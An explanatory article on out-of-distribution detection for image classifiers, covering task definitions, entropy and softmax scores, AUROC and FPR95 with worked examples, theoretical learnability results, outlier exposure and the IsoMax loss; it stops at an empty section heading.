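# Detecting inputs unlike the training data: entropy-based detectors, Deep SVDD and contrastive one-class classifiers

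## What a detector of unfamiliar inputs does

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a model in use receives an input unlike its training data. For example, an image classifier trained on aeroplanes, cars, ships, trucks and six kinds of animal has no output for "none of these". Given a photograph of an apple, it returns one of its ten labels, perhaps "frog", and perhaps with a high probability. Someone who sees only the output cannot tell it from a correct answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, observed that classifiers often fail silently in this way, and proposed standard tasks and metrics for detecting such failures.

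The importance of detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on the setting. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) mentions a food classifier that receives selfies, which is a nuisance at worst. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives more serious cases: a diagnostic model that classifies an unknown disease as one it was trained on, and a driving system that should hand control to a person when the scene is unfamiliar.

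A detector consists of an anomaly score and a threshold. The anomaly score S(x) is a number computed from the input x that should be higher the less x resembles the training data. The detector flags x if S(x) is at least the threshold λ and accepts it otherwise. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) use this form in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for nearly 40 methods. The score may be computed from the outputs of the classifier that the detector guards, or it may come from a separate network. Researchers disagree about what such scores measure, and the right threshold depends on how harmful missing an unfamiliar input is compared with a false alarm.

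Many papers use the opposite, a confidence score that is high for familiar inputs, and flag inputs that score below the threshold. Multiplying either score by −1 gives the other, but anyone reusing published code should first check which one it computes.

### Four names for similar tasks

An input from the same distribution as the training data is in-distribution, or "normal" in papers on anomaly detection. An input from a different distribution, often one with classes absent from training, is out-of-distribution (OOD). Anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and OOD detection are four lines of research that try to separate the two. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers use these names interchangeably.

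Most of the confusion can be cleared up by asking whether the training data contains one class or many, whether the training examples carry class labels, and whether the system must also identify the class of each accepted input. The table below roughly follows Yang and colleagues' answers, and their examples with handwritten digits illustrate the differences.

| Task | Classes in training | Class labels | Must also classify? | Example |
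|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | One, or several treated as one | Not needed | No | Train on one digit, flag the other nine |
| Novelty detection | One or several | Optional | No | Train on six digits, flag the other four |
| Open-set recognition | Several | Needed | Yes | Train on six digits, name those six, flag the other four |
| OOD detection | Several | Usually needed | Usually | Train on one dataset, name its classes, flag images from another dataset |

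Yang and colleagues illustrate anomaly detection with a "not-hotdog" detector, for which hotdogs are normal and steaks, rice and cats are all anomalies. The detector has to accept both French and American hotdogs, but it doesn't have to tell them apart. According to Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020) in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, when an OOD detector is attached to a classifier, all the classifier's classes count as "normal", but the labels distinguish among them, and the system must also predict the right class for each input it accepts. A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs better but makes classification worse therefore fails at one of the system's two tasks.

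Anomaly detection and novelty detection differ mostly in purpose. People who look for anomalies usually expect errors, fraud or defects, while those who look for novelties want to keep what they find, often as training data for a new class. When there is only one training class, the task is also called one-class classification. *One-Class Classification* (Perera, Oza and Patel, 2021) does not distinguish it from one-class novelty detection.

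The surveys disagree on what to call the case where nobody has cleaned the training data, so that some anomalies may be among the normal examples. Salehi and colleagues reserve "anomaly detection" for this case, while Perera and colleagues call it outlier detection and assume that one-class training data is entirely normal. Practitioners therefore have to check each paper for what a method assumes about its training set, because the name of the task doesn't reliably indicate it.

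Open-set recognition and OOD detection differ mainly in how researchers test them. Open-set researchers usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, whereas OOD researchers use other datasets whose classes do not overlap with the training classes. Open-set researchers also discourage training on extra data, which OOD researchers often allow. The two fields have since become less distinct. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found no open-set papers at the top venues that used vision-language models, which match images with text, and concluded that OOD detection had absorbed open-set recognition.

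Vision-language models have changed the definition of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. CLIP, the model that most of this work uses, learned from such a large collection of images and captions that few inputs are unlike its training data. Miyai and colleagues therefore count an input as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes that the user names. The same photograph can then be in-distribution for one user and OOD for another, with no change to the model.

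### From embedding to entropy

A neural network classifier processes an image in layers. The input to the final layer is a vector called the embedding, often a few hundred numbers long. Ideally, training places the embeddings of similar images close together. The final layer converts the embedding into one number per class, called a logit. A higher logit means a better match with that class.

Logits can take any value, so the classifier passes them through the softmax function to get probabilities. With logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$ for N classes, the probability of class i is

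$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities always add up to one, which is the mathematical reason the classifier had to label the apple as one of ten other things. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as −8, −9 and −10, so an image that matches every class badly can produce the same output as one that matches its class well.

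Entropy summarises how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes:

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. For a classifier with three classes and logits 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The three terms of the entropy sum are then 0.27, 0.34 and 0.22, for a total of 0.83 nats. Entropy is lowest, at 0, when one class has all the probability. It is highest when all N classes are equally likely, at ln N, which is 1.10 nats for three classes and 2.30 for ten. A classifier's predictive entropy for an input is the entropy of the probabilities it gives for that input, and a high value suggests that no class stands out.

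The exponential in the softmax makes the probabilities, and therefore their entropy, sensitive to the size of the logits. Doubling the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the ranking of the classes but raises the top probability to 0.867 and lowers the entropy to 0.44 nats. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute much of the overconfidence of softmax classifiers to the fast-growing exponential. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

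### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a bad yardstick here. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. Researchers instead use measures that treat the two kinds of input separately, and a toy example shows how they work. Suppose a detector gives these anomaly scores to twenty in-distribution and five OOD inputs:

- In-distribution: the nineteen even numbers from 2 to 38, and one stray 60.
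- OOD: 21, 37, 45, 55 and 71.

AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution input. The 20 in-distribution inputs and 5 OOD inputs form 100 pairs. The OOD input at 21 outscores ten in-distribution inputs, the one at 37 outscores eighteen, those at 45 and 55 outscore nineteen each, and the one at 71 outscores all twenty. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 86 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.86, or 86%. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". That curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability defined above.

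AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but less useful for running one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. In the example, 95% of the twenty in-distribution inputs is nineteen, so the threshold goes just above 38. The detector then accepts two of the five OOD inputs, those at 21 and 37, and FPR95 is 40%. Some papers, including that of Macêdo and colleagues, report the complement, TNR@TPR95, which is the share of OOD inputs that the detector correctly flags at the same threshold. In the example it is 60%.

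The same change in scores can affect the two kinds of measure very differently. If the OOD score of 37 had been 39, AUROC would have risen only from 0.86 to 0.87, while FPR95 would have fallen from 40% to 20%.

FPR95 depends on which class counts as positive. The definition just given treats in-distribution inputs as the positives. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the example, catching 95% of the five OOD inputs requires catching all five, so the threshold drops to 21 and the detector flags ten of the twenty in-distribution inputs. The same scores therefore give an FPR95 of 50% instead of 40%. AUROC does not depend on the choice, provided the sign of the score flips along with the labels.

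AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare OOD inputs are. With the threshold just above 38, the toy detector flags three OOD inputs and one in-distribution input, so 75% of its alarms are correct. If the same five OOD inputs were mixed with 2,000 in-distribution ones and the error rates stayed the same, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms along with the three correct ones. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the share of alarms that are correct and so changes with the mix of inputs.

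Their noise images show that a detector can work even with a badly overconfident classifier, because it only needs the scores to be in the right order. The classifier gave the noise a top softmax probability of 91% on average, but it tended to give real digits a higher one, so this score separated the two with an AUROC of 90%.

### The test data

Most experiments on detectors draw on a handful of labelled image collections:

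- MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9.
- CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs, spread over 100 classes.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour photographs of the digits on house fronts.
- ImageNet, in its usual version, contains about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.
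- Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, with 200 categories and smaller images.

For an OOD test, researchers train on one dataset and use others as the unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues paired CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet as hard cases, since all three show specific objects, and with MNIST and SVHN as easy ones. They first removed 1,203 Tiny-ImageNet images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes, because the test would otherwise have penalised a detector for correctly accepting them.

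A one-class test needs only one dataset. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual protocol. One of the ten classes in MNIST or CIFAR-10 counts as normal, and the detector trains only on that class's training images (about 6,000 and 5,000 respectively). It then scores all 10,000 test images, with the other nine classes serving as anomalies. Repeating this for each class gives ten detectors and ten AUROC values. The labels are used only to select the training images and evaluate the scores.

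The protocol is easy to run and repeat, but about nine in ten test images are anomalies, whereas in a factory or a hospital anomalies would be rare. The task may also have become too easy. In 2021 Perera and colleagues wrote that one-class methods did well on simple collections such as MNIST but generalised poorly to CIFAR-10. Three years later Miyai and colleagues put one-class performance on the common CIFAR tests at around 99% with CLIP, and gave this saturation as one reason why research on the task had slowed.

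### Three ways to get a score

Entropy-based detectors treat evenly spread class probabilities from a classifier as a sign of an unfamiliar input, so they need labelled training data with several classes. Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD), which Ruff and colleagues introduced, needs only normal data. It trains a network to place the embeddings of normal inputs close to a fixed centre, and scores a new input by its embedding's distance from that centre. Contrastive one-class classifiers learn embeddings by pulling together matching inputs, typically two altered copies of the same image, and pushing others apart. Some versions add a separate classifier whenever a new class arrives.

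## Deciding what should be flagged

Every new input differs from the training data in some way, if only in its exact pixel values, so someone has to decide which differences count. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common in it, a model that correctly learns the frequency of each breed will rate a typical dog about 100 times less likely than a typical cat. A detector built on that model would flag dogs before cats, which is useless to someone who wants to find pictures of other animals and doesn't care about breed.

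### A new class or a new style

Researchers usually distinguish two ways that inputs can differ from the training data. A semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training, while a covariate shift changes what the inputs look like but not their classes. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs, with the dogs photographed on grass. A fox is a semantic shift, even though it looks much like a dog. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is a covariate shift, because the correct label is still "dog".

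If X is the input and Y its label, a covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y|X), while a semantic shift changes P(Y|X). Tamang and colleagues let P(X) change in a semantic shift too, whereas Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, hold it fixed. Letting P(X) change suits detection better, since photographs of a new class are nearly always a new kind of input.

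Whether a detector's decisions are correct can depend on whether it is meant to flag new classes or new styles. Suppose a classifier is trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and its detector flags a printed 7 but accepts a handwritten letter A. The 7 belongs to a class in the training data but is printed, while the A is handwritten like the training data but belongs to a new class. Both decisions are wrong if the detector is meant to find characters outside the classifier's classes, but right if it is meant to find printed characters among handwritten ones.

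Most OOD research takes the first view. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution, because a classifier should still call it a dog. Their "full-spectrum" test adds altered ImageNet pictures to the in-distribution side, including 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, and a detector scores lower if it flags them. All the methods they tried did much worse on this test than on the standard one.

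Standard tests often mix the two shifts. Wang and colleagues note that researchers commonly test ImageNet classifiers on Places, a collection of scene photographs that differ from ImageNet in both class and appearance. A detector could do well on this test by responding to style alone. To separate the effects, Wang and colleagues use other categories from the larger ImageNet collection to test for new classes, and corrupted or redrawn pictures of the known classes to test for new styles.

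A classifier may be a poor choice for flagging new styles. As Li and colleagues note, engineers design image classifiers, and the altered copies of images used to train them, to keep predictions steady when the style changes. The better this works, the less the predictions reveal about a change of style. For many uses, such as reading scans from a different hospital, a model that stays accurate despite the change is also more useful than one that flags it.

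Semantic shift and covariate shift both come in degrees. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) provides 64 sets of 5,000 generated images, with a level of each shift recorded for every image. Which inputs should be flagged also depends on what the system is for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares a cleaning robot and a delivery robot that work in the same hospital but encounter different things there. Before training, the builder should therefore write down which classes to accept and which changes of style to tolerate, and collect test inputs that should be accepted as well as ones that should be flagged.

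### The case against using classifiers

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on the known classes is the wrong tool for flagging new ones, and that better scoring formulas won't fix this. Training favors features that separate the known classes from each other. A network trained to tell cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what distinguishes dogs from both, and if a dog shares a feature that marks trucks, the network may classify it as a truck with high confidence.

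On this view, the user wants to know the probability that an input came from a different distribution, and the usual scores don't measure it. Entropy measures how unsure the classifier is about which label to give. Distance in embedding space measures how unusual the input is in terms of the features the classifier happened to learn. An ambiguous photograph of two familiar objects can have high entropy, and a completely unfamiliar object can have low entropy.

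Li and colleagues first show the problem with embeddings on a small scale. They trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they then gave it dogs, their embeddings landed almost entirely on top of those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding is from the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the embeddings spread in each direction. A detector using it got an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

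Li and colleagues split the errors of the Mahalanobis detector into parts for networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier, which they called an oracle, on the embeddings of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) images. No real detector could be trained this way. The oracle still made mistakes on ImageNet-OOD, a hard test set of categories that don't overlap with ImageNet's 1,000, and Li and colleagues call this part of the error irreducible. Another part came from irrelevant directions in the embedding space. When they used the OOD images to choose which directions to keep, the detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on two other test sets, Textures (close-ups of surfaces) and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), so a builder who doesn't know what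 the OOD inputs will look like can't choose the directions in advance.

Output scores also did poorly in tests. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and so have several defensible labels. The scores separated these ordinary images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also classified pictures of stripes from Textures so confidently that every score did about as well as chance.

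The main error rates are averages over 14 networks, each tested on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. With the top softmax probability as the score, the average FPR95 was 66.5%, so the detector missed about two in three unfamiliar images. Entropy and two other output scores also averaged over 60%. Results varied widely by network and dataset. With entropy, FPR95 ranged from 85.5% for a small network on ImageNet-OOD to 30.7% for a larger network, pre-trained without labels, on Textures.

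One of their experiments is weaker evidence than it looks. They tested a language model trained on Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They treated SNLI, a similar dataset built from image captions, as OOD, and every score had an FPR95 of at least 95%. But SNLI uses the same three labels in a different style of text, so a user who only wants new classes flagged would want the detector to accept it.

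### Do the usual remedies help?

Li and colleagues also tried the standard remedies. Combining output scores with embedding distances helped on only some test sets. Larger networks with more training data did better, but even with the largest, pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5%.

Bayesian methods keep a range of plausible network parameters instead of a single setting, and treat disagreement among the resulting predictions as a sign of an unfamiliar input. But this disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar inputs don't become any rarer. In a test with three classes, more training data made this kind of detector worse.

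A more natural remedy is to drop the classifier and model the density of the training data, p(x), then flag inputs where the density is low. This also leaves something out. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{ID})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}$$

where ID stands for in-distribution. A model of the training data supplies only the denominator of the first fraction. Li and colleagues illustrate the consequences with in-distribution inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the in-distribution data flags inputs far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A terrible model, with its mean far out to the left, flags whichever inputs are largest, and gets 0.92.

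The terrible model wins only because its error happens to suit these OOD inputs. If they had a mean of −2 instead, its AUROC would be 0.08, while the perfect model would still get 0.86. The example shows the value of knowing where the OOD inputs will be. Zhang and Wischik build on the same point in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, where they defend the likelihood ratio, the first fraction on the right, as a principled score. To use it, the builder must choose a stand-in for the OOD distribution, which is again a decision about which differences matter.

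### How well does the critique hold up?

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) later supported the central claim. It compared detectors with an oracle in 19 settings, including documents and text. The oracle, a linear classifier trained on labelled out-of-distribution examples, reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to in-distribution data matched it.

The size of the gap matters more to a builder than its existence, and the size varied widely. When the unfamiliar class was office memos, plain embedding distance scored 0.937 and the oracle 0.985, a gap many users could accept. When the class was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the oracle scored 0.88.

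Balachandran also found that a faulty test can make a good detector score badly. A detector based on how embeddings move when parts of the network are switched off had an AUROC of 0.326 on the memos, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The memos had been in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. An AUROC well below 0.5 is a reason to check for this error before concluding that the detector is at fault.

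*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) independently supports the point about label uncertainty. In classifiers trained on partly mislabelled data, most mistakes on in-distribution inputs were low-confidence (93.2% in the pooled results). The scores of these mistakes overlapped with those of OOD inputs, so a detector based on confidence cannot reliably separate the two.

The claim that classifiers discard the necessary information is less secure. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) cites some research finding that ordinary training can lose the information that distinguishes OOD inputs, and other research finding that a linear classifier on a layer detects OOD inputs better the more tightly that layer clusters the embeddings of each class. "Irreducible" is also too strong a word for the error. Li and colleagues' oracle was linear, so a more flexible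 one might have found differences that it missed. The error is also specific to one network's embeddings, and a network trained differently may keep the features that this one dropped.

The critique is therefore best read as a warning against assuming that a classifier's scores show whether an input is unlike the training data. The scores can work well when the features that separate the known classes from each other also separate new classes from the known ones. Training doesn't guarantee this, and in-distribution data alone can't show whether it is true.

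### What theory can guarantee

Whether any method could do better with only in-distribution data depends on how many kinds of OOD input it has to handle. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames detection as a statistical test of whether a single input x comes from the training distribution or from some member of a family of alternatives. The guarantees any method can offer become weaker as that family grows.

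Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, work out what is possible for several such families. Let $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ be the error rate of a detector h on in-distribution inputs, $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ its error rate on OOD inputs, and α the share of inputs that are OOD. The overall error rate, or risk, is

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

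If the detector also has to classify the inputs it accepts, wrong labels count towards $R^{\text{in}}$. Detection is learnable if a single training algorithm, given enough in-distribution data, brings the risk as close as desired to the lowest that the available detectors allow. It must do this for every pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions under consideration, at a rate that doesn't depend on the pair.

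When in-distribution and OOD inputs overlap, the best detector can't be learned from the training data alone. Suppose in-distribution inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 2, and OOD inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 3. A number between 1 and 2 could be either. If OOD inputs are rare, the best detector accepts everything in that region, and if they are common, it flags everything there. The training data contains no OOD inputs, so it can't be used to determine which case applies. Fang and colleagues prove that when every pair of distributions is allowed, detection is not learnable for any set of detectors that offers more than one way of dividing the inputs. They prove a similar result for AUROC.

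Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection can fail even when there is no overlap and the set of detectors has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the set can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees that learning is possible. The proof assumes that for any input, some detector in the set flags it, and that there is no limit on how many inputs a detector may accept. Neural networks of a fixed size typically meet both assumptions when the number of possible inputs is infinite.

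Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen this result. They drop the limits on the set of detectors and let the amount of training data needed vary from one pair of distributions to another. Detection is still not always learnable when the two distributions don't overlap, because infinitely many pairs fit any finite training set. A detector that is safe against all of them has to flag nearly everything it hasn't seen, including new in-distribution inputs. If half of all inputs are OOD, every algorithm has an expected error rate of at least 25% on some pair.

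Learning becomes possible again under further assumptions:

- **A finite number of possible inputs.** If there is also no overlap, a large enough neural network will do. This is technically true of digital images, but a CIFAR-sized picture can take 256 to the power of 3,072 different values, so the guarantee is of little practical use.
- **A limited list of in-distribution datasets.** For each one, there must be a single detector that is close to the best possible on the in-distribution data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient when the inputs are bounded.
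- **Well-behaved densities.** Fang and colleagues require the density of the combined data to stay between fixed limits, and some available detector to make no errors. Garov and Chaudhuri instead assume no overlap and a known limit on how abruptly one of the two densities can change.
- **A gap.** Every OOD input lies more than some known distance τ from every possible in-distribution input.

Under the last assumption, Garov and Chaudhuri use a very simple algorithm that accepts any input within τ of a training example and flags everything else. No OOD input can be that close, so the detector never accepts one. As the training set grows, the accepted region covers more of the in-distribution inputs and false alarms become rare. The number of examples needed depends on the data, unless the builder also knows a limit on how widely the in-distribution inputs spread.

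This result qualifies the "wrong questions" argument, because the algorithm is a distance-based detector that provably works if there is a gap in the space where it measures distance. In Li and colleagues' dog experiment, the embedding left no gap between dogs and cats. The theorem does not apply to such an embedding, so the practical problem is to train one that separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones without training on the unfamiliar ones.

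The theory is least useful in the hard cases, where new classes resemble the known ones. Fang and colleagues say it is an open question whether detection is feasible there. Their results are also less favorable for one-class detectors. With one known class and a standard neural network, any overlap between known and new data makes detection unlearnable, but they conjecture that there are exceptions when there are several known classes.

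### From the data to the method

No detector is universal, but the available data narrows the choice. Anyone with labelled classes can use an entropy-based detector, or ignore the labels and treat everything as one normal class. Entropy doesn't work when there is only one class, because a classifier with a single label always gives it a probability of 1.

Training on known outliers adds information that in-distribution data lacks, but mainly about similar outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "other" class. It correctly put bottles and cans in "other" but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Fang and colleagues regard access to out-of-distribution examples during training as a strong assumption.

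| Data at hand | Methods it permits | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Several labelled classes | Entropy or another score from the classifier's output; distance in its embedding space | Features that separate the known classes also separate new ones from them |
| One normal class without labels | Deep SVDD; contrastive one-class classifiers | The embedding keeps anomalies away from normal inputs |
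| Labelled classes and some known outliers | Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about the outliers; an extra "other" class | The outliers met in use resemble the known ones |
| Classes arriving in sequence | A new one-class classifier for each class; one classifier updated for each class, with a score for unknown inputs | Scores from separately trained classifiers are comparable; updates preserve what the classifier learned about older classes |

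## Building a detector from a classifier's entropy

Anyone with a trained classifier already has an entropy-based detector, because predictive entropy can serve as the anomaly score and takes almost no time to calculate. Macêdo and colleagues use the negative entropy, which they call the entropic score, so that inputs judged in-distribution score higher. The formula in a longer version of their paper gives the entropy itself, so a detector that used it and accepted high scores would rank inputs in reverse order.

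The standard alternative to entropy is the top softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used as their baseline. With two classes, both scores always rank inputs in the same order, because entropy depends only on the top probability and falls as that probability rises. With more classes, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. If a ten-class classifier gives its top class a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats when one other class has the remaining half and 1.79 nats when the other nine share it equally. Whether this extra information helps depends on how the classifier was trained.

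### Why ordinary training works against the detector

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one training image is $-\ln p_k$, where k is the correct class. The loss approaches zero only as $p_k$ approaches 1, and the entropy then approaches zero too. Training therefore keeps pushing entropy down long after the network has learned to classify its training images. In *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss* (Macêdo and Ludermir, 2021), ordinary networks reached 99.9% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. At that point a network can still reduce its loss by making its logits larger. If the first class is correct, doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14.

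The loss doesn't limit how large the logits become for inputs outside the training set. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Matthias Hein and colleagues on why networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can be very confident about inputs far from their training data. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually stays in a single region, where the gaps between logits usually grow in proportion to the distance. The top probability then approaches 1, and the entropy approaches 0.

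Pixel values have a limited range, so no real image can be arbitrarily far from the training data. But the argument shows that distance alone doesn't raise the entropy, and in practice the entropy of unfamiliar images is often low. When Macêdo and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and set the threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, entropy flagged only 33.2% of the house numbers in SVHN, and the top softmax probability flagged 32.2%.

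### Training for high entropy on known outliers

If training lowers entropy everywhere, one remedy is to raise it again on inputs that the classifier shouldn't recognise. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich proposed this under the name outlier exposure. The builder collects a set of outliers, which should differ from both the training classes and the inputs later used for testing, and adds a second term to the loss:

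$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p_k(x) + \lambda\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i(x')\right)$$

Here x is a labelled training image, x′ is an outlier, N is the number of classes and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when all N classes have the same probability, which is also when entropy is highest. The network therefore learns to make low-entropy predictions for the training images and high-entropy predictions for the outliers.

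Outlier exposure helps much more on some datasets than on others. Macêdo and colleagues added it to ordinary classifiers and measured the share of OOD images that entropy flagged, averaged over three test sets. The share rose from 53.3% to 93.8% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and from 90.1% to 99.9% for one trained on SVHN, but only from 22.3% to 23.0% for one trained on CIFAR-100. When Macêdo and Ludermir later tested outlier exposure with the same type of network on CIFAR-100, they got 36.4%, with a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points over five runs.

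The result on SVHN may be good because almost any photograph of something else is unlike a house number, so the outliers don't need to be well chosen. CIFAR-100 has 100 varied classes, which makes it harder to find outliers that teach the network where the known classes end. According to Macêdo and Ludermir, methods that use additional data, such as outlier exposure, also need twice as much GPU memory during training.

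### How IsoMax keeps entropy high

Macêdo and colleagues developed IsoMax (isotropy maximization loss) for use when no outliers are available for training. It replaces only the classifier's final layer and loss.

An ordinary final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, plus a constant. Training such a layer separates the classes, but it doesn't require the embeddings of each class to lie close together. IsoMax instead learns one prototype $p_j$ for each class j, a point in the same space as the embeddings. The logit for class j is the negative of the distance from the embedding f(x) to that prototype:

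$$z_j = -d_j, \qquad d_j = \lVert f(x) - p_j \rVert$$

The closer an embedding is to a class's prototype, the higher that class's logit and therefore its probability. "Isotropy" means that the logits depend only on these distances, not on direction. Ordinary gradient descent trains the network and the prototypes together.

Distances alone don't solve the problem with entropy, because cross-entropy training would still push the top probability towards 1. IsoMax therefore multiplies all distances by a constant during training, the entropic scale $E_s$, which is set to 10:

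$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IsoMax}} = -\ln\frac{e^{-E_s d_k}}{\sum_j e^{-E_s d_j}}$$

After training, the classifier drops the scale and computes its probabilities from the plain distances:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}$$

The nearest prototype is the same with or without the scale, so the predicted class doesn't change.

For example, suppose there are two classes, and the embedding of a training image is 1.0 from its own class's prototype and 1.5 from the other. With the scale, the correct class has a probability of 0.993 and the loss is 0.007, so further training changes the network little. Without the scale, the same distances give a probability of 0.622 and an entropy of 0.66 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69. A network trained without the scale would need a gap of 5 between the two distances to get the same loss, and its predictions would then be as confident in use as in training.

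The effect is stronger with more classes. With ten classes, an image at distance 1.0 from its own prototype and 1.5 from each of the other nine gets a top probability of 0.943 with the scale and 0.155 without it. The entropy without the scale is 2.29 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30, so the probabilities are nearly uniform even though the image is clearly closest to its own prototype. IsoMax probabilities are therefore useful for ranking inputs, but not as estimates of the chance that a prediction is correct.

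Removing the scale affects the detector only if it changes that ranking. With two classes it can't, because the entropy depends only on the gap between the two distances, and a larger gap means lower entropy at any scale. With three or more classes the order can change. Suppose input A is at distances 1.0, 1.3 and 2.0 from three prototypes, and input B is at distances 1.0, 1.4 and 1.4. With the scale, A has the higher entropy, 0.191 nats against 0.177, because the entropy depends mostly on how close the second-nearest prototype is. Without the scale, B has the higher entropy, 1.08 against 1.03, because its third prototype is also fairly close. This is consistent with the finding of Macêdo and colleagues that most of the improvement in detection disappears if the scale is kept at inference.

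Macêdo and colleagues also distinguish the entropic scale from temperature calibration, which divides a network's logits by a constant after normal training. Calibration changes only the output, while the entropic scale is applied during training and so affects what every layer learns. They trained a network with a scale of 1, then tried raising and lowering its temperature tenfold. Both versions detected unfamiliar inputs less well than a network trained with a scale of 10.

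The theoretical motivation is the physicist E. T. Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, which recommends choosing the highest-entropy probability distribution that fits what is known. IsoMax follows the principle only loosely. Its loss contains no entropy term, and Macêdo and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the result has the maximum entropy.

### Choosing the scale and implementing the loss

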